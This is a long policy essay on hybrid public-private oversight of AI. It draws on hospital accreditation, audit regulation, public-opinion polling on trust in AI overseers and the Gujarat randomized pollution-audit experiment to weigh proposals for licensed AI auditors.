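# Hybrid Public-Private Oversight of AI When Government and Industry Are Both Distrusted

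## What is a hybrid oversight body, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A hybrid oversight body is an organisation outside government that checks or regulates firms, and that the state empowers, licenses or supervises. Such bodies inspect hospitals, audit company accounts, police stockbrokers and test medical devices. Researchers and legislators have proposed similar ones for artificial intelligence, and supporters argue that they could win trust that the government and the AI industry both lack.

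American hospitals show how the arrangement works. A hospital that wants payment from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, must first show that it meets minimum health and safety conditions. It can either ask a state agency for an inspection or pay a private accreditor. If the accreditor approves the hospital, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, treats the conditions as met. In the 2021 fiscal year, 3,503 of 4,272 hospitals (82%) used the private route, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). Associations of doctors and hospitals founded the best-known accreditor, the Joint Commission, in 1951.

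### Five jobs

Congress, CMS and accreditors divide the work behind a hospital's certificate. Congress set the goal by making Medicare payment depend on patients' health and safety. CMS then wrote standards that an inspector can apply. Each accreditor writes its own standards, which must match or exceed those of CMS, and must send inspectors to the hospital at least once every three years.

An accreditor can withhold its approval, but only CMS can remove a hospital from Medicare, and the two do not always act together. The Joint Commission withdrew accreditation from the King-Drew hospital in Los Angeles in early 2005, but the hospital was still in Medicare when the National Health Policy Forum's *Hospital Oversight in Medicare* described the case soon afterwards. Conversely, CMS (2026) told state inspectors that some facilities it had expelled from Medicare for breaking the conditions were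 still accredited.

The remaining role is that of the overseer, which supervises the checkers. CMS reviews an accreditor's programme before approving it for up to six years at a time. Until March 2020 it also sent state inspectors to repeat a sample of the accreditors' inspections within 60 days. A repeat inspection by someone else is called a backcheck. CMS suspended these backchecks during the pandemic and has since turned to sending observers on the accreditors' own inspections. When CMS (2026) announced new rules for accreditors, its administrator, Mehmet Oz, said that CMS watches "the watchmen". CMS has rarely refused an accreditor. Between the 2011 and 2021 fiscal years it approved 53 applications from accreditors and denied none, although accreditors withdrew four more and left eight incomplete.

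Two common terms describe how much of this work the state hands over. In co-regulation, the state sets goals or limits and a private body writes or enforces the detailed rules. In third-party certification, which is narrower, someone other than the seller and the buyer judges whether a product, firm or system meets a standard. Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation meets set requirements. The term can be confusing because it applies both to organisations such as hospitals and to the bodies that certify others.

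### Four ways of dividing the work

Financial auditing is the standard example of licensed private auditors working under a public overseer. Companies listed on American stock exchanges hire accounting firms to audit their books. A 2002 law requires these firms to register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects and disciplines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, oversees the PCAOB.

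An industry self-regulator checks firms with its own staff. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for American stockbroking firms, examines the firms and fines them, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves the rules and hears appeals. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, so they cannot choose a more lenient examiner.

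When certifiers compete, the organisations they check can choose among them. EU states designate "notified bodies", private or public organisations that check products against EU law, and the maker of a riskier medical device picks one and pays it. In 2021 a hospital could likewise choose among four accreditors with approved programmes.

A legislature can also give a single nonprofit special status in law. The Joint Commission had this status from Medicare's creation in 1965. Its standards became the first Medicare conditions, and no federal body oversaw it until 1972, when Congress allowed federal checks on its work and let federal officials set higher standards. GAO, the congressional audit office, has noted that Congress later removed the special status. Since July 2010, the Joint Commission has needed CMS's approval like its competitors. The PCAOB is also a chartered nonprofit, but Congress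 gave it the job of overseeing auditors and left the auditing to private firms.

| Form | Goals | Standards | Checking | Punishing | Overseeing the checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private auditors (US company accounts) | Congress and SEC | PCAOB for audits, with SEC approval | Accounting firm that the company hires | SEC for companies, PCAOB for auditors | PCAOB, under the SEC |
| Supervised self-regulator (US stockbrokers) | Congress and SEC | FINRA, with SEC approval | FINRA | FINRA, with appeal to the SEC | SEC |
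| Competing certifiers (EU medical devices) | EU law | EU law and European standards bodies | Notified body that the maker hires | Notified body withholds a certificate; national authorities take products off the market | National authorities |
| Chartered nonprofit (Joint Commission, 1965–2010) | Congress | Joint Commission; federal officials could go higher from 1972 | Joint Commission | Joint Commission withdraws accreditation; federal officials end Medicare payment | Nobody at first; federal officials from 1972 |

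Proposals for AI borrow from all of these. The most far-reaching is *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023). It proposes that a government set the outcome it wants, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can show they achieve it. Companies would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators, which could write requirements, monitor compliance and penalise violations. Government would largely hand over those three of the five jobs, but would still set goals and provide oversight.

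*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would give less authority to private bodies. Private auditors with deep access to confidential information would verify the safety and security claims of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Governments would set minimum requirements for auditors' independence and competence and enforce consequences for negligent or misleading audits. The paper also recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with government holding final approval over its standards. Some American bills and laws provide for a related body, the independent verification organisation, which a government designates or licenses to assess AI systems.

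### Why neither side seems enough

All these arrangements address the same problem, which is that buyers cannot check a seller's safety claims for themselves. A patient cannot inspect a hospital's infection control, and a business that licenses an AI model cannot see how the developer tested it. The seller knows far more than the buyer and gains from overstating its product's safety. This also hurts careful sellers. Brundage and colleagues point out that a responsible developer pays for its precautions while a careless one can make similar claims at lower cost, and buyers who cannot tell them apart have little reason to pay extra for care.

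Limited staff, limited expertise and conflicts of interest all make it hard for a government to inspect everything itself. In the mid-2000s, American state agencies spent most of their inspection capacity on nursing homes, which private accreditors did not cover, and the National Health Policy Forum doubted that the agencies could take on many more hospitals. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough AI specialists and to keep up with new kinds of model. They overstate this a little, given their own evidence that government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Those cases show that a government can do the work, but not that it can do it for every model and every update. A government also has reason to want favourable results if it buys AI for its armed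 forces or counts on the industry for economic growth.

Hadfield and Clark describe two deficits. Governments have a technical deficit, because statutes and court rulings translate badly into controls on a fast-changing technology. Leaving the standards to industry creates a democratic deficit, because companies and their standards committees answer to no electorate. They would be making a political choice about how much risk to health or political stability a society should accept in return for more efficient services.

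AI makes all of this harder, mainly because AI companies hold the evidence. State inspectors who doubt an accreditor's report on a hospital can inspect the hospital themselves, but someone who doubts a report on an AI company usually needs that company's permission to investigate. At the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. The few with more access worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of their findings. Some systems are never released outside the company that built them. Findings also become outdated, sometimes within days, because developers keep changing their products.

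An inspector also cannot rely on examining the designer's work, as one might with an engine. Hadfield and Clark stress that machine-learning companies release software produced by a training process rather than written by a programmer, so even its makers may fail to predict how it will behave.

Much of the expertise is in the same few places, including the expertise behind these proposals. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which a regulatory market would regulate. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems or could sell audits, including Apollo Research, METR and UL Solutions. These ties are no reason to dismiss their arguments, but they show how hard it would be to staff an auditor with people who know the technology and have no stake in it.

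### What it would mean for such a body to be legitimate

Trust can be misplaced, so it helps to distinguish two meanings of "legitimacy." Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an institution is rightful. Earned legitimacy is the standing that its conduct justifies. This follows a distinction in political science. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, explains that normative theories set criteria an institution ought to meet, while empirical theories concern whether people accept it. A patient who relied on the accreditation of a hospital that Medicare had expelled gave the accreditor more credit than it had earned. A scrupulous auditor whom nobody has heard of has earned more legitimacy than people perceive.

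An institution can also draw legitimacy from different sources. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from people's say in decisions, from output legitimacy, which comes from results that serve them. In *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014), he ties the pair to Abraham Lincoln's government "by the people" and "for the people". Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between is competent, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to those it affects.

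Schmidt argues that two of these sources, good results and a strong public voice, can each make up for weakness in the other. In this account, even excellent procedure can't make up for weakness in either, but bad procedure damages both. Schmidt's example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal obscured the Commission's achievements and strengthened critics' complaint that the EU was undemocratic.

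This is awkward for hybrid bodies, because they mostly have procedure to offer. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, describes two ways to justify decisions among people who disagree, which are to seek the widest possible agreement among those affected or to follow the majority. Voters don't elect accreditors or auditors. A licensed auditor has the majority's authority only indirectly, through the legislature that created the licence, and it can seek agreement only by giving affected groups seats on its board. Its results are also hard to judge, because ten years without a disaster may mean that the audits worked or that nothing would have gone wrong anyway. Schmidt's argument is theoretical and concerns a public authority backed by elected governments, so it may not fully apply to a private auditor. If it does, a hybrid body with impeccable procedures will still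 need visible results or a real say for the public.

### Capture, underfunding and the case for hybrids

Hybrid bodies tend to fail in two ways. One is capture, in which the body comes to favor the interests of those it oversees, or of the politicians who control it, over the public's. The other is underfunding, which leaves the body with its formal powers but without the money or staff to use them.

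Early hospital accreditation had conditions that could lead to both. The National Health Policy Forum reported that in the mid-2000s the associations of doctors, dentists and hospitals behind the Joint Commission held 21 of its 28 board seats, and that accreditors got most of their revenue from the facilities they inspected. This is an auditee-pays system, in which the firm being checked chooses and pays its checker. Maryland's health secretary complained in 2004 that accreditors had "uncomfortably close ties to the industry they survey". The federal government has since raised a similar concern about accreditors that also sell advice to the hospitals they judge. CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026) describes such an accreditor as a private entity that profits from an "inherently governmental function". The fees and board seats show that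 the industry could influence its accreditors, but they don't show that it did.

Meanwhile, the overseer, CMS, was short of money. It backchecked about 1% of accredited hospitals. Raising the share to 5% would have increased the yearly cost from $2.6 million to $4.8 million, in a programme that spent hundreds of billions, but the Forum doubted that CMS would manage it soon. Fees from auditees give an overseer steady income, but they also give the industry influence over it. Public funding avoids that influence but lets politicians underfund a body they dislike.

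The argument for hybrid bodies is that people can trust them even when they distrust both government and industry. The state can revoke a private auditor's licence, which gives the auditor a reason to risk displeasing its client. The auditor's independence from ministers protects its findings from political pressure, and its specialists have knowledge that officials lack. Brundage and colleagues add that private auditing spreads power over AI among institutions with "different incentives, expertise, and failure modes". The opposing view is that a hybrid body attracts both kinds of distrust. People who suspect the companies will object that they pay the auditor, people who suspect the government will object that it issues the licence, and both groups will be pointing to a real weakness.

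Which view of these bodies' conduct is right depends heavily on how the public and private halves divide the work. Suppose, for illustration, that a private auditor and a public overseer each fail one time in five. If the overseer independently repeats the auditor's checks, both will miss a dangerous fault only one time in 25. If instead the overseer only writes the standards and the auditor does all the checking, safety depends on both doing their part, and oversight fails nine times in 25, more often than either body does alone. With a backcheck rate of 1%, Medicare was much closer to the second arrangement. Even a full second check adds little if both bodies rely on evidence that the company selected, because they will tend to miss the same faults.

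## Whom do people trust to oversee AI?

The case for hybrid oversight assumes that people who distrust both the government and the AI industry would trust a body that belongs to neither. Pollsters have tested parts of this assumption in the United States and Britain since 2024. Large majorities in both countries want someone to oversee AI, but they agree much less about who should do it. Their answers depend on which possible overseers the pollsters list and what job they describe.

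### Partnerships and "none of the above"

RAND, an American research organisation, surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 and weighted their answers to match the adult population. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports the results. RAND first asked how important it was that "a responsible entity (such as the U.S. government or a non-profit organization)" oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 78% answered 6 or higher and 48% answered 10. Few people would object to a responsible entity monitoring such systems, so the wording probably raised the 78% figure somewhat, but it less easily explains why 48% chose the highest rating.

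The next question was about future AI systems: "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" People chose one of seven answers, which were listed in random order. Among those who picked a specific arrangement, more than half chose a multinational partnership or a public-private one. Private firms and the US government had moderate support.

But the most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues interpret it as having no opinion, which is plausible for many respondents. The list had no separate "don't know" option, though, so anyone who distrusted every candidate would have given the same answer. These data therefore can't show how many people distrusted every candidate, and those are the people a hybrid body most needs to win over.

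The question is also about running AI, while a hybrid oversight body would check AI that somebody else runs. The public-private partnership that Sargent and colleagues have in mind is a consortium of companies, universities and public laboratories that would run the AI itself. Someone could trust that consortium to operate a powerful model and still want an outsider to inspect it, and trusting an auditor to inspect a model does not mean trusting it to run one.

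People's circumstances and other answers also affected their estimated odds of choosing each option over "none of the above." With each extra point of importance that people gave to monitoring, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership rose by about 23%, and their odds of choosing the US government by about 12%. The rise for a public-private partnership was only about 2%, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the Americans keenest on oversight were not especially drawn to the hybrid option. Men's odds of choosing that option were about 2.6 times those of women, and people in households earning $100,000 or more had about 2.9 times the odds of those in households earning under $25,000.

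### Independent experts

The best polling evidence for hybrid bodies comes from surveys that offer independent experts as a choice. Fathom, an American nonprofit that works on AI governance, has run several. *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) asked 2,036 people in August and September 2025 how much they trusted each of several bodies to "ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails". It found that 56% trusted independent subject-matter experts, "including those from groups representing the public interest". Fewer trusted nonprofits (51%), technology companies (50%), state agencies (44%), federal agencies (42%) and elected officials in Washington (35%).

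Fathom concludes that Americans trust independent experts far more than government or industry. This is fair for government but overstates the gap with industry, which was only six points behind. The mention of the public interest may have helped the experts a little, although "independent organizations" scored nearly as well without it, at 54%. The word "independent" is also favorable, and it appeared in both descriptions.

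The ranking has been fairly stable. In July 2024, Fathom (2024) surveyed 1,515 registered voters and found that AI companies scored 50%, the federal government 45% and elected officials 39%, all below the leading option. In spring 2026, Fathom's *AI Governance* reported 71% for experts, 61% for technology companies, 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. Three of these four figures had risen by nine points or more in well under a year. A change in the questionnaire or the sample could explain part of such a general rise, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

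Fathom also has a stake in the answer because it promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), which Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* calls "a key component" of its work. It published its 2026 results while state lawmakers were considering bills to set up an IVO system, according to Fathom's *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails*. Its interest is in a policy rather than a product, since it takes no money from corporations, including AI developers.

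That interest matters most for Fathom's finding that 67% of Americans had a positive impression of the IVO framework and 17% a negative one. Fathom describes an IVO in favourable terms, as an independent, expert-led organisation that verifies whether AI systems meet safety criteria. An opponent might have mentioned that a company could choose its own verifier from a market of them. An IVO system would also need a good deal of cooperation between government and technology companies. When Fathom's 2025 pollsters asked about the two working together on guardrails, only 43% were confident that they could do it and 47% were not. The contrast suggests that people like hybrid oversight more when it is described as the work of independent experts than when it is described as a partnership between government and technology companies.

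Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar preference for experts. In October 2026, respondents could name up to three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Experts outside government and the industry came first with 48%, while 33% chose a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, 21% chose AI companies, 21% chose an international organisation, and 17% trusted nobody on the list. Navigator is not a neutral pollster either. *Most Americans Support the Freedom to Vote Act* (Bennett, 2021) described Navigator's purpose as helping advocates and officials "make and win key policy arguments". Still, its result does not depend on Fathom's questionnaire. It also shows the limits of the experts' support more clearly, since about half of respondents left them out of their three choices.

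### When the choice is government or company

In June 2026, while Anthropic and the US government were publicly disputing the safety of a new AI model, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 US adults "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% did not know enough about the dispute to have an opinion. Verasight also asked more generally who should have the final say when government and AI companies disagree about safety, and 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies, and 35% were unsure.

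This seems to conflict with Fathom's 2025 survey, in which technology companies scored eight points higher than federal agencies, but the two polls asked about different things. Fathom's respondents rated each body separately, on a task that companies plausibly know how to do. Verasight's respondents had to choose between bodies, one of which would have been judging its own product. Someone could consistently think that technology companies are good at building guardrails and that none of them should rule on its own model.

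People trust the individuals in charge even less. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 24% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had little or none. By contrast, 61% trusted technology companies in Fathom's spring survey. One possible reason is that "technology companies" reminds people of familiar products, while "leaders of AI companies" reminds them of a few famous executives.

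Verasight did not offer independent experts as a choice in the Anthropic question, but it did ask about outside review. In that survey, 89% of respondents supported requiring independent third parties to review the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% wanted the federal government to have the power to block a risky system. Respondents were also suspicious of rules that the industry had proposed for itself, which 43% thought mainly served the companies and 9% thought mainly protected the public. These results weaken the case for private oversight as a replacement for the state, because most of the people who wanted outside reviewers must also have wanted a government that could act on the reviewers' findings.

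### The party in power

Americans' confidence in government regulation of AI depends partly on who is president. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked about it in 2024, under Joe Biden, and again in February 2026, under Donald Trump. The table shows the share of adults with little or no confidence, as reported in Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. Each party's figure includes independents who lean towards it.

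| Little or no confidence in | Group | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | All adults | 62% | 67% |
| | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | All adults | 59% | 59% |
| | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| | Democrats | 59% | 65% |

Overall distrust of government rose by only five points because a nine-point fall among Republicans partly offset a 20-point rise among Democrats. Opinion about companies also split along party lines, although the overall figure did not change. The partisan split over government had appeared by spring 2025, when Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively.

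Although Democrats distrusted the government, Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found that they, too, were more likely to trust the government than Anthropic to judge the disputed model. Similar shares of Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%) wanted the government to have the final say in such disputes.

Neither party has gained the public's trust on AI, either. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults in which 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports that distrust of large technology companies also crosses party lines.

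Americans are sharply divided by party over who would regulate AI better, though less than they are on most subjects. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. Seventy-three percent of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump. This 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight policy areas in the survey.

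Democrats and Republicans trust independent experts about equally. In Fathom's 2025 survey, 59% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans trusted them, whereas 40% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans trusted federal agencies. Verasight found similar agreement on outside review, which 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans favoured. These results may be the best argument from polling for having people outside government check AI. However, a government licence could weaken this advantage if people came to see the licensed experts as the president's.

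Some experimental evidence suggests that a politician's name can lower support for a proposal. Verasight asked people about making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. It told some respondents, chosen at random, that the idea came from Senator Bernie Sanders, a well-known figure on the American left. Naming Sanders lowered support from 59% to 48% among Republicans and from 69% to 64% among all adults. If Verasight split its sample evenly, the five-point difference among all adults is about as large as the margin of error for that difference. The Republican drop is larger but comes from fewer people.

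The Sanders test was about who should own AI, but its method would also work well for studying who should oversee it. An experimenter could describe the same audit to everyone and randomly vary who performed it, who licensed the auditor and who paid, whereas ordinary polls change several of these at once. An experimenter could also put a certification label on some AI products and not others, then see which ones people chose to use. This would measure behaviour instead of opinion.

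### Responsibility and trust in Britain

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, commissioned one of the more carefully sampled surveys on AI. According to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, 3,513 of the 5,650 people invited from a randomly recruited panel took part in October and November 2024. Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) reports that 58% of them thought an independent regulator should be most responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely, and 58% chose the companies developing AI. These shares add up to 116%, so at least 16% of people must have named both.

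The Institute takes this as strong support for responsibility shared between public and private bodies. But people can hold a company responsible without trusting it. Most would hold a carmaker responsible for its brakes without letting it certify them. In the same survey, 88% thought it important that government or regulators, and not just private companies, be able to stop the use of an AI product that risks serious harm. People aged 18 to 44 named companies more often than regulators, while those over 55 named regulators more often.

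*Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports a second poll by the Institute, which asked more directly about trust. Of 1,928 British adults, 51% did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. When asked about AI regulation, 84% worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's, which is a fear of regulatory capture, and 89% said it was important that AI be regulated independently.

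Half of Britons in the 2024 survey also said that decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, while 27% said that they did. Expertise alone would not resolve this complaint, even if the experts were respected and independent. One option in the survey was an independent oversight committee with citizen involvement. In Northern Ireland, 48% chose it, a higher share than in the other UK nations, although the sample there was small. Politics matters in Britain too. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) found that people's positions on the left–right and libertarian–authoritarian scales shape their attitudes to AI and its regulation.

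### How the list of answers changes the winner

These surveys can look contradictory until one compares what each pollster offered.

| Survey | Job described | Form of the choice | Independent experts offered? | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | Manage and operate advanced AI | One of seven | No | None of the above |
| Fathom, 2025 | Ensure proper guardrails | Rate each body | Yes | Independent experts |
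| Navigator Research | Regulate AI | Up to three | Yes | Independent experts |
| Verasight | Judge one model's safety | Government or Anthropic | No | Not familiar enough |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Ensure AI is used safely | Several answers possible | No, but an independent regulator was | Regulator and AI companies, tied |

Independent experts ranked first both times they were an option. When they weren't, people chose a partnership or the government, or gave no answer. Experts might well have ranked above both partnerships in the RAND survey if it had included them.

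Support for international oversight can depend heavily on how it is described. Multinational partnerships did well in Sargent and colleagues' study, but only 21% of Navigator's respondents chose an international organisation when given the example of one run by the United Nations. In its spring 2026 survey, Fathom found 83% support for slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most tasks, until its risks were better understood. When Fathom made people choose, 49% preferred coordinating on AGI internationally and 41% preferred keeping full US control.

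Support for verification held up better in a similar test. In the same survey, 86% still considered trust and verification important "even if it slows innovation". But Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that, on child safety, the public was divided over timing, between requiring verification before launch and allowing faster release with continued monitoring. A proposal for AI auditors has to specify when verification should happen, which general enthusiasm for independent review doesn't settle.

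Reputable surveys can get different results from nearly the same question. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field, includes a 30-country survey that the polling company Ipsos ran in March and April 2025. It found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and Singapore's figure was 81%. Pew's global survey that same spring put American trust at 44%. Pew asked about regulating AI "effectively" and counted people with "some" trust, which may explain part of the gap. Since two such similar questions gave results 13 points apart, a six-point lead for experts over companies is weak evidence that people trust experts more.

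Some respondents also agree with whatever a pollster proposes. Pew Research Center (2026) used this habit, called yea-saying, as one of three measures of data quality in a study of online surveys that anyone can join. Yea-saying could inflate the very high support for "independent review" and "independent standards" when a pollster offers no competing option. It is less of a problem where people must choose between bodies, as in the Navigator and RAND surveys.

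### What opinion can tell a designer

The surveys are good evidence of how legitimate people consider an oversight body that a pollster has described to them in a few words. They show fairly clearly that Americans in both parties like the idea of independent experts checking AI, and that most people want the government to keep the power to act. A legislature that created such a body would probably not face much public hostility at first.

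People's first impressions may not last once the body has a name, a budget and a record. A single poll cannot show whether trust would survive a scandal. Pollsters would have to ask the same question, ideally of the same people, before and after one. When Pew repeated its question about federal AI regulation, Democrats' distrust had risen by 20 points in about two years, a period that included a change of president. An auditor that had just approved a dangerous model might lose the public's trust even faster.

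Polls cannot measure earned legitimacy. Respondents who trust independent experts have not seen those experts' contracts or inspected their work, and most of Verasight's respondents knew too little about a prominent safety dispute to take a side. An auditor deserves their trust only if it reports problems that its client would prefer to hide. To find out whether auditors do this, researchers have to look at what auditors have done.

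## When does a private auditor side with the firm it audits?

In most audit markets, the audited firm pays the auditor, so an auditor that reports a serious problem may lose the client. Economists have measured how private checkers respond to that pressure in Indian factories, American garages and the bond market. In the Indian state of Gujarat, they also changed who hired the auditors and compared the resulting reports.

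### What the auditor gains and risks

Suppose an auditor finds a fault and must decide whether to report it or to shade the report, which means making it kinder than the facts. Let q be the chance that honesty loses the client and V the value of that client's future business. Let p be the chance that someone detects a shaded report and L the auditor's loss if that happens, including fines, other clients and perhaps a licence. An auditor that cares only about money gains from shading when

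q × V > p × L

Suppose a client is worth 100 to an auditor and the penalty for shading a report is 500. If an honest report has a 50% chance of losing the client (q = 0.5) and a shaded one has a 2% chance of being discovered (p = 0.02), honesty costs the auditor 50 on average and shading costs 10. The auditor therefore does better by shading, even though the penalty is five times what the client is worth. An overseer can reverse this by checking often enough to raise p to 0.2, which raises the expected penalty to 100. Having someone other than the client assign the auditor also reverses it, because q falls to zero and the auditor can no longer lose the client by being honest.

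These quantities depend on one another and on the market. A client has no reason to leave a strict auditor if every other auditor is equally strict, so q depends on how lenient the others are. V grows if the auditor also sells the client advice. L may be small in practice if the overseer never takes away a licence, whatever the statute allows.

The formula also leaves out some of the gains from cheating, such as bribes and the cost an auditor saves by inventing its findings instead of doing an honest audit. If inventing them saves 20 in the example above, cheating still pays when q falls to zero, by 20 against 10. Assigning auditors may therefore achieve little unless someone also pays them enough to do the job and checks that they have done it.

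### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court created the state's audit scheme in 1996, after farmers sued the government over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, the same firm could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report.

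Few people thought the scheme worked. Board officials suspected that some auditors were holding back, but one told the HKS Case Program (2016) that "we had no proof". A group of plant owners sued in 2005 to end the audits, complaining that the board never acted on the reports, and lost in 2010. Plants that disclosed a price paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

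The board let four economists test a different system. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results. The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers chose 233 at random for the new system and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors as before.

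Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges were certified to audit a different class of plants, so they did not compete for the same clients. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' readings received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

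Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there had reported only 7% of plants as over the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a factory's boiler. The colleges found 59% over it. The auditors had also put most plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading would attract little attention. The colleges' readings did not cluster in that range, as they might have if factories had been aiming for it, so the auditors had evidently made up many of the figures.

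| | Plant hires its auditor | Auditor assigned, paid centrally and backchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

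The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although some auditors evidently still preferred a figure just below the limit. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations at the plants to which the researchers had assigned them. The improvement therefore did not come from attracting more honest firms, which suggests that much of the dishonesty came from the terms on which auditors worked. A regulator that had only looked for more honest auditors might have hired many of the same firms.

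Plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, reports a 28% reduction. The estimated reduction is less certain than the estimate for false reports because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had records of violations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

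The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest ones. They probably responded most because they had the most to fear from the board. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit. Accurate audits changed behaviour where the state was ready to punish the violations they revealed.

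### What the experiment leaves open

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The 80% reduction is therefore the effect of the whole package, and the experiment doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. The researchers argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could collect the higher fee and still take side payments if there were no backchecks, and a reputation for leniency would still win clients if auditors were backchecked but not randomly assigned.

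The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported at assigned plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend. The timing is consistent with an effect of the bonus, but the researchers introduced it at every assigned plant at once, without a random comparison group. Auditors also seem to have become more accurate at plants under the old system after one of their clients there received a surprise visit. This suggests that the risk of detection mattered in itself, although Duflo and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

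Around 30% of plants in each system filed no audit report in a given year, and better incentives for auditors did not change that. The experiment also lasted only two years, which may be too short for auditors to start bribing the people who backcheck them. Still, Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, though the benefit estimate rests on strong assumptions about the harm that pollution does.

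Audits in the experiment were easier to check than many others because a second person with the same equipment could measure the same chimney a few days later. A large gap between the two readings was good evidence that one was wrong. By contrast, two competent auditors could honestly disagree about whether an AI developer's safeguards are adequate. An overseer could still backcheck their work, but without an agreed right answer it would be harder to tie their pay to accuracy.

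### What Gujarat kept and what it dropped

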